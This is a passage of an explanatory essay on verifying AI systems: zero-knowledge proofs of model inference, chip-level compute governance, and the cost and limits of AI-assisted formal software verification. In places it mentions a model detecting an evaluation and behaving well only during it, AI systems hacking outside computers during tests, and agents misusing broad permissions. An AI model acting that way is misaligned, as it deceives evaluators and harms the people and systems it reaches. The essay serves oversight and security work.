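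Proofs of this kind became much faster in 2026. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, or 1,000 tokens in about 9 seconds.

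That speed requires proving 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports only 17 tokens a second for a single request. FlashProve also benefits from the model's design, which uses only about 17 billion of the weights for each token.

Solberg's Sable generates proofs for longer replies from smaller models. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents.

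| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Time compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

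Sable's proofs suit open models, whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices among likely words and the point where the reply ends. This comparison comes from Solberg, who built Sable, but a FlashProve proof does still pass if the provider cuts a reply short.

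#### The integer problem

Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests the chip processes at once. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers, which can change one word of the output and then everything after it.

Converting the model to whole numbers changes its behaviour a little. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two standard tests, its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Customers might accept these differences, but the provider then has to serve the whole-number version. If it serves the ordinary one, its replies will sometimes fail to match the version in the proof even when the provider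 is honest.

Song's FlashProve-Next, also from November, is designed to solve this by checking the ordinary model in small pieces and allowing each piece a proven amount of rounding error. It checks only a random sample of the pieces to reduce the computation needed. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is at most (1/2)^105, so even a provider that made billions of attempts would be very unlikely to succeed once.

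At this setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 691 samples instead of 105. Song argues, however, that common ways of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly the whole computation. The prototype is also still slow, taking 450 seconds for a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

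#### Proofs of training

A treaty that limits training would need evidence about how a company produced its weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, the proof work for a 512-token sample took 131 seconds. At that rate, one machine would take about 81,000 years to cover a training run of 10 trillion tokens, so for now such proofs can only serve as spot checks.

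### Choosing between a signature and a proof

Attestation adds a few percent of overhead, whereas producing a zero-knowledge proof takes dozens of times as much computation as producing the reply. However, the proof doesn't require outsiders to trust the chip manufacturer, its secret keys or the server's owner.

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 1–3% for well-configured text generation | 40–95 times the cost of running the model |
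| What it can cover | Almost any program | A whole-number version of one model, in the fastest systems |
| What outsiders must trust | The manufacturer, its keys and its firmware, and that nobody has tampered with the server | The cryptographic assumptions, the description of the model and the program that checks proofs |

The last item in the table is itself software and could have bugs. FlashProve comes with two checking programs, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. Anthropic's researchers proved in Lean that the slow one accepts only what the security theorem allows, and the two programs agreed on every test proof. But as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

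A provider can prove a random sample of its replies instead of every one. Suppose it records a fingerprint of each reply as it sends it, and an auditor later requests proofs for 300 replies chosen at random. If the provider used the wrong model for 1% of replies, the auditor would catch at least one with 95% probability (1 − 0.99^300). Proving one reply in a thousand would add less than 10% to the provider's computation, even at FlashProve's highest overhead.

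Some methods take less computation but require outsiders to see more of the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes compact fingerprints of the numbers inside a model as it runs, which a checker can use to detect whether someone has changed the model. The checker needs a copy of the weights, so the method works for open models but not for a company's secret ones. The *Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs* paper proposes committing to the whole calculation, which takes 6 milliseconds, and then opening only a few randomly chosen paths through the network. Each check gives less certainty, though, and reveals some of the weights.

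### Chips that enforce rules

A proof of which model produced one reply doesn't rule out secret training on other chips. To rule that out, outsiders need evidence about everything a chip does, and some researchers want to build chips that provide it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, set out such a design for ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

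In this design, each powerful chip sits in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists rules the supervisor could enforce, such as limits on the number of operations or the size of the training data, or a ban on running without a licence.

Suppose two states agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model without permission from both. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach this limit in 11.6 days. The supervisors would add up the operations for the job and stop it at the limit unless they received a licence signed by both states. The company would not have to show anyone its data or code. Like the device that limits outgoing data, the supervisors might be simple enough to verify formally.

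#### What exists so far

In 2025 the supervisor design was still only a concept, according to *Toward a Global Regime*. The paper suggests simpler measures in the meantime, such as licences that a chip needs to keep running.

Checks on a chip's location are closer to general use because the United States wants to stop companies from smuggling AI chips to China. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for US government audits.

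One way to check a chip's location is to have a nearby server send it a challenge and time the signed answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. This again depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who extracts it can answer from a different machine.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its new requirement for cloud companies suggests that some form of location check is feasible.

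#### Tampering and surveillance

The physical attacks on trusted execution environments cast doubt on the security of supervisor chips, since a state that wanted to cheat would have laboratories and years to attack the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that researchers still have to work out how to protect the components from tampering.

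Forged reports are less of a threat to limits on large training runs, which need many chips. An owner who extracts one key can forge a report about one machine, but would have to disable thousands of supervisors to evade a limit on training. If the owner had altered 5% of its chips, an inspector who examined 100 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided that the alteration leaves a trace. Such inspections help against secret training but not against a small stolen model, which can run on a few chips.

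Old chips are another gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) supports the use of supervisor chips but predicts that existing chips will run for years with few or no guarantees. A limit that covered only new chips would therefore be weak at first and strengthen as the old ones wore out.

Whoever controls the updates to a processor that monitors every instruction could reprogram it to copy a company's secrets or shut down a rival country's data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes open-source designs that confirm compliance without revealing how a company develops its models. States could also require several signatures for every update, so that no government could change the processor's rules alone.

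These answers seem adequate for the chip's design. It is harder to check that a factory built the chip to that open design, and states that distrust each other would probably want to inspect the manufacturing too.

### Linking identity to evidence of safety

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs identify the program or weights that produced a result, but they don't show whether the system is safe. To determine that, a regulator also needs a formal proof or an evaluation of the system.

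A formal proof can be linked to the exact program that is running. If a regulator accepts the certificate for the cold-store controller and records the fingerprint of the program it covers, attestation can then show that this program is the one running. This addresses Ammann's worry that a proof might apply to some other system. The regulator still has to trust the thermometer and the proof's assumption about the weather.

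For language models, which have no such proofs, the regulator has to rely on evaluations. An evaluator might ask a model 1,000 questions about making weapons and receive with each reply a proof that it came from the weights behind commitment C. If customers later receive proofs for the same C, the provider can't have submitted a different, more cautious model for testing. But the proofs would still be valid if the test was poor, either because the evaluator asked the wrong questions or because the model detected the test and behaved well only during it.

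A model's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, filters and tools, so a commitment to the weights alone would let the provider change these after the test. Song's commitment also covers the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word. Providers update their models often, and even a little further training changes the weights, which then need a new commitment. The evaluator then has to repeat the tests or find good reason to believe the old results still apply.

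## What scaling would cost and whether it should come first

seL4 took 20 person-years of work, which is why few companies followed its example. AI has sharply reduced the work required, so the questions now are how much of the world's software people could afford to verify and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

### The price of a proof

Most of the evidence comes from single projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a compiler proof that took about 96 hours with AI, whereas a comparable one had taken months by hand. Lean FRO reports an AI-assisted proof that took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months, which would be a speed-up of four or five times.

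Writing out the finished proof is probably a small part of the cost. The proofs for open-source libraries average about 750,000 lines for each entry point. At ten tokens a line and $25 per million tokens, writing that many lines would cost less than $200. The total is higher, perhaps many times higher, because the model also reads error messages and existing lemmas and writes attempts that fail. Checking also takes time. If each check takes ten minutes, an agent that waits for the result can make at most 144 attempts a day, however fast the model writes.

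Reusing proofs saves a lot of work when programs share code. Suppose 100 programs of equal size each consist half of their own code and half of the same C library routines. Verifying each program separately means verifying 200 halves, but proving the shared half once reduces that to 101. In machine code, the same routine sits at a different address in each program, so the theorem has to hold for any address. The compiler also must not have altered the routine to suit one program.

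It is harder to measure how fast AI provers are improving. Anthropic compared models on only 36 tasks. If a model passes 18 of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

### A $134 million projection

Theorem, Anthropic's partner on the library proofs, estimates that proving speed doubles about every two months. It projects that about $134 million would pay for proofs covering 95% of the machine code in the Nix collection of more than 100,000 software packages by the end of 2027. Nix is a system for building and installing software. Theorem is a start-up that sells verification and, according to VentureBeat, has raised $6 million, so it has an interest in optimistic figures.

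The total depends heavily on how often the speed doubles. The simple calculation in the table assumes that work starts in November 2026, that spending stays at $9.6 million a month, and that each dollar buys twice as much proof whenever the speed doubles. The first row is Theorem's projection, and the other rows keep the amount of work the same but change the rate of progress.

| How proving speed changes | Cost of finishing by the end of 2027 | Time and cost at $9.6 million a month |
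|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 months | $134 million | 14 months, $134 million |
| Doubles every 4 months | $825 million | 2 years, $230 million |
| Doubles every 6 months | $1.4 billion | 2 years 9 months, $310 million |
| Doubles every 2 months until the end of April 2027, then stops improving | $580 million | 4 years 1 month, $470 million |
| Never improves | $3.5 billion | 30 years, $3.5 billion |

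If progress is slower than Theorem expects, insisting on the deadline makes the project much more expensive. If speed doubled every four months, a funder who could wait until late 2028 would pay $230 million instead of $825 million. Even on Theorem's own assumptions, only 8% of the proofs would exist after seven months, when half the money would be gone, and half of all the work would fall in the last two months. A funder should therefore judge the project by its speed, measured every few months, rather than by the share of code covered.

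The share of machine code that has been verified is also an imperfect measure of safety. The unverified 5% would probably include some of the hardest programs to verify, and attackers could concentrate on those.

### Why large programs may cost disproportionately more

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is much less hopeful about large programs. The little data available suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, and that specifications grow in line with the code. The essay infers that effort grows with the square of the program's size. With seL4 as the reference, a program of n lines would take

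20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years

to prove by hand. A program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, and Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take 320 million. If AI made the work 100 times faster, the same effort would cover a program only ten times larger.

The essay assumes that no project could get more than 7,500 person-years of work, a 2008 estimate of the effort that went into writing the Linux kernel. It concludes that a tenfold speed-up from AI might make programs of around 500,000 lines feasible, and a hundredfold speed-up might raise that to around a million lines. It describes speed-ups of 3 to 10 times as the most plausible over the next few years.

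This formula is based on one project, and a kernel's parts are unusually interdependent. If a program of 100,000 lines divides into ten equal parts that rely on each other only through short specifications, the same formula gives 10 × 20 = 200 person-years instead of 2,000. Narrower properties also need shorter specifications. The proofs for 123 libraries took only weeks, which suggests that the essay was too pessimistic about small and medium-sized programs, at least for freedom from crashes. These proofs are weaker evidence about a web browser, because Chrome has about 50 million lines and nobody has shown that such a program divides neatly into parts.

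### What cheaper proofs leave undone

Many programs run several threads at once, and the threads' steps can interleave in any order. If two threads each read a balance of $100, subtract $10 and write back the result, the balance may end up as $90 instead of $80. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and a proof has to cover them all. The multi-core version of seL4 was still unverified when the cyber-resilience essay appeared, and the essay expressed doubt that AI would help much with the conceptual problems. Later, in 2026, researchers proved a theorem about xv6, a teaching operating system that is tiny compared with Linux. The theorem covers power cuts and every order in which eight processor cores, devices and interrupts can act.

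Developers constantly release new versions of their code, and each one needs an updated proof. When a developer fixes a flaw that the proof did not cover, users can either install the fix before anyone has verified it or keep the flawed version until the new proof is ready. AI should shorten this wait a great deal. If the specification has not changed, nobody has to read the repaired proof, so the delay could fall to the time it takes to find and check it.

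Old systems pose a different problem, because banks and governments still run many programs in COBOL, a 1959 language to which each vendor added its own extensions. A proof about source code requires a precise definition of what every statement means, and when researchers tried to write one for COBOL in the 1990s, it covered only 40% of the language. Proving that a translation into a modern language is faithful would require the same definition. Engineers could instead verify the compiled program, which requires only a model of the processor. But they would still have to find out what the program is supposed to do, and its original developers may have left.

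#### Too few people to read specifications

Kleppmann guessed in 2025 that perhaps only a few hundred people had the expertise to write such proofs. AI has made this less of a constraint, but somebody still has to judge the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements, but the agent preserved the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need six and a half working weeks to read the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs once.

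Properties that apply to almost any program, such as never crashing, need far less of this work per program. Anyone who wants to scale quickly will therefore tend to favor them over the properties that distinguish a correct payment system from an incorrect one.

#### Getting people to use the result

Verified software has often gone unused. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting web connections, but most applications still use OpenSSL. The two have different interfaces, so switching would mean rewriting parts of every application. Programs compiled with the verified compiler CompCert can run more slowly, because nobody has verified some of the optimisations that other compilers use. Coding style was also an obstacle when Firefox adopted code from the verified cryptographic library HACL*.

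Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library that AI wrote entirely in assembly, tries to avoid several of these problems. It supports every algorithm in pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python library, and runs on six types of processor. It also works with rustls, a Rust library for encrypted connections, so some applications could use it without being rewritten. Lean proofs show that each routine computes the right result, so its developers can optimise aggressively without fear of breaking it. The proofs also cover timing, which Microsoft and Apple left to testing.

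Hansen (2026) argues in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that cheap proofs will achieve little unless ordinary engineers know that verified code is possible and are comfortable asking for it. Hansen is right that people have to ask, but may be too pessimistic about how much they must learn. Most people who benefit from a verified encryption routine in Windows will never know it is there. Programs written for a single company are harder, because its own engineers have to write down what they want.

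A proof can be worth its cost to users as a group but not to any one of them. Suppose it costs $1 million and saves each of 10,000 companies $5,000 a year in expected losses. The total saving is $50 million a year, but a single company that paid for the proof would need 200 years to recover the cost. In practice the cost falls mostly on the maintainers of open-source projects, who may be volunteers. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* finds proof uneconomical in most contexts but increasingly attractive for infrastructure on which many other systems depend. Individual users have the least reason to pay for proofs of such infrastructure, which makes a good case for government or philanthropic funding.

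### The case for putting proof first

Galois argues most strongly for putting formal verification first, and calls the process of proving a system correct "the last patch you need". With help from Claude Mythos and other models, Mozilla's engineers repaired 423 security flaws in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months. Attackers can search with similar models, and defenders need to find every flaw because an attacker needs only one good one. Galois also mentions an attempted intrusion into the Monterrey area's water system by attackers using Claude and GPT models. It wants proofs for parts such as memory isolation, access control and cryptography.

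That phrase overstates what verification achieves, since a verified component still needs a patch when its specification turns out to be incomplete. Mozilla's experience also supports the opposite conclusion, because Mozilla fixed the flaws in a program far too large to verify completely. Patching can evidently become much faster when an organisation has enough staff. The argument for proof is stronger for software whose maintainers cannot keep up with patching, and for devices that owners rarely update.

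Galois is testing its case on WireGuard, which encrypts connections for many private networks and industrial control systems. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a joint project with the company Math, Inc. to verify the roughly 1,200 lines of C that perform WireGuard's handshake in the Linux kernel. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived the project and funds it. Galois will use Rocq and an established set of tools for verifying C, while Math, Inc. will attempt the same proof in Lean, where the tools are newer. Each aims to show that the code follows the protocol's specification and never misuses memory. If they fail, they will publish exactly where the tools or the AI fell short.

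This is a sensible experiment because the code is already in use and two teams will attempt the same task. But success would be weak evidence about large programs. The essay's formula implies that 1,200 lines would take less than four person-months by hand. The formula may well underestimate the difficulty of cryptographic code in a kernel, but even at seL4's average effort per line, the work would take only about two and a half person-years.

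Governments are funding related work, including ARIA's cybersecurity projects. DARPA's PROVERS programme is developing tools that would let engineers without training in formal methods keep proofs up to date as software changes. Private funding could soon exceed what both agencies spend, since the OpenAI Foundation plans to commit possibly billions of dollars to making society more resilient to AI. Only part of that would go to cybersecurity, and even less to proofs.

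The cyber-resilience essay divides such funders' options into two kinds of bet. One is a large effort to improve AI provers until they can handle programs of more than a million lines. The safer one is to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a plan for adoption. Candidates for this include the database SQLite (156,000 lines), which is in most smartphones, and Firecracker (50,000 lines), which keeps Amazon's cloud customers separate from each other.

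### Other ways to spend the money

$134 million would employ 670 software maintainers for a year at $200,000 each. This is a serious alternative, because maintainers have patched only a small share of the flaws that AI has found. More maintainers would reduce that backlog immediately. They would also be useful if the money later went to proofs, since somebody has to accept the patches that a proof requires.

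Trying to prove that software has no bugs can also reveal bugs, so a funder may get a useful list of flaws even if the proof is only half finished. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to write formal descriptions of one of the company's software tools and got 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, though it did not establish that the tool was correct.

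**Memory-safe languages.** About 70% of security vulnerabilities involve memory safety, according to the cyber-resilience essay. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors without a proof. In Google's Android, memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because engineers wrote new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. For new software, using these languages gives much of the benefit of a memory-safety proof with little extra effort.

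For old software, the choice between rewriting and proof is closer. Rewriting a C library in Rust can introduce new bugs or break programs that rely on the old library's quirks, whereas proving the existing code correct leaves it unchanged unless a flaw turns up. DARPA is funding research on automatic translation from C to Rust, which would reduce the work of rewriting, as AI reduces the work of proof. Rewriting and proof also work well together, as they do in Microsoft's SymCrypt.

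Fuzzing is cheaper than either, and Anthropic's library proofs depended on fuzz tests that developers had already written. If a project has no fuzz tests, developers should usually write some before anyone attempts a proof, because the tests find the easy bugs and give the prover a starting point.

Proof should therefore come first for a fairly small group of programs. These programs are compact and change slowly, very many people rely on them, and people can say precisely what "correct" means for them. Cryptographic libraries, kernels and the code that isolates cloud customers from one another fit this description. For a browser or a hospital's records system, faster patching and safer languages would probably prevent more harm per dollar at present. As proof gets cheaper, more programs will join the first group, but the group will grow more slowly than the cost per line of proof falls.

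### Breaches in which the software worked

Many attackers never need a bug. The table compares five well-known cases by what a proof could have done.

| Case | How the attackers succeeded | Would a proof have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | They exploited a flaw in a web framework about two months after a patch came out. | Yes, if the specification had ruled out running code from a visitor's request. Installing the patch would also have worked. |
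| SolarWinds, 2020 | They added a backdoor while the company was building its software, and about 18,000 customers received it in a signed update. | Only if customers had checked that the update matched a program someone had verified. |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | They logged in with a leaked password to an old account that required nothing else. | No. A second login factor would probably have stopped them. |
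| Log4j, 2021 | They sent text that made a popular logging library fetch and run their code, using a feature its developers had added on purpose. | Only if someone had thought to forbid this in the specification. |
| Bybit, 2025 | They altered the web page on which the exchange's staff approved transfers, and staff unknowingly signed away about $1.5 billion. | A proof about the program that moved the money would not have helped, since the signatures were valid. |

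Log4j, the most instructive case for formal verification, is written in Java, which already prevents most memory errors, and the attack worked without crashing it. So a proof of the kind Anthropic and Theorem produced would have missed the problem. A specification saying that logging a message must never run code from the message would have exposed it. That rule seems obvious now, but the feature that broke it had been in Log4j for years before its danger became widely known.

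Five chosen cases can't show how common each kind of attack is. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that attackers first got in through a software flaw in 20% of cases and with stolen or guessed credentials in 22%. Most of the rest began in other ways, including phishing. Even perfect software would have blocked the initial entry in only about a fifth of those breaches, though it might have limited what attackers could do once inside. But the data is from 2023 and 2024, before AI became good at exploiting flaws, so software flaws probably account for a higher share now.

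Access control is the obvious remedy for stolen passwords. A second login factor costs very little, and removing old accounts costs less. It would be strange for an organisation that has done neither to start by paying for proofs. But the people who could write specifications for SQLite are mostly not the people who would set up a hospital's logins, so proofs and access control compete for money more than for talent.

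### Verified software and unaligned models

People who worry mainly about AI systems pursuing unintended goals have a more fundamental objection. Verified software does not change what a model tries to do. If an agent has permission to email customers, a verified mail server will deliver a misleading email as correctly as an honest one. They think money for proofs about software would be better spent on understanding and training the models.

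The usual reply is that secure software limits the damage a misaligned model can do. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) gives as one reason for stricter checks that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked other organisations' computers during tests. A proof that rules out a software flaw stops such a system from getting in through that flaw, just as it stops a human criminal. This works whatever the model's goals are, and it doesn't require understanding what happens inside the model.

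That reply works only for harm that requires breaking into something. A model that already has broad permissions, or that can persuade people to grant them, can do damage through software that works correctly. AI agents will have more permissions as companies hand over more work to them. So although verified software is a reason to worry less about a contained model, it doesn't justify giving that model more freedom.

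Taylor, who founded the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants public, standardised tests for AI systems that include formal reasoning checks. This would put some of the effort into evaluating models directly. Such tests can't prove that a model is aligned, because nobody has a specification for alignment, but they could check a model's work in areas such as mathematics where correctness has a precise meaning.

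### Could better provers do harm?

The same tools could help attackers. A failed attempt to prove a program safe may produce a specific input that breaks it, and attackers can run the tools on any open-source program. Publishing a fix is risky too, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, then exploit it on computers still running the old version.

However, attackers don't need proofs, because existing AI models already find more flaws than maintainers can repair, and an attacker with one working flaw has no use for a proof that there are no others. Such a proof is valuable mainly to defenders, so the net effect of better provers looks favourable in the long run. But there could be a dangerous period in which provers reveal flaws in old code faster than users install the fixes. Proof projects can shorten this period by reporting flaws to maintainers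 before publishing them.

The other worry is that better provers will speed up AI in general. A proof checker can score millions of a model's attempts without human help, which makes proofs about programs good training material. A model that learns to find loop invariants may also get better at programming and mathematics, and so at AI research. People who think AI is advancing too fast to control have reason to dislike this, even if the proofs are useful.

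AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to train on such tasks, so a few million dollars from a charity would probably change little, though a billion-dollar effort to build better provers might change more. Funders who share the concern can instead pay for specifications of important programs, models of processors, tools for reviewing specifications, and help for maintainers who adopt verified code. None of these does much to make a model more capable. Benchmarks are harder to classify. Both Galois and the cyber-resilience essay call for more of them to show which methods work, but AI developers can train their models on the same kinds of tasks.
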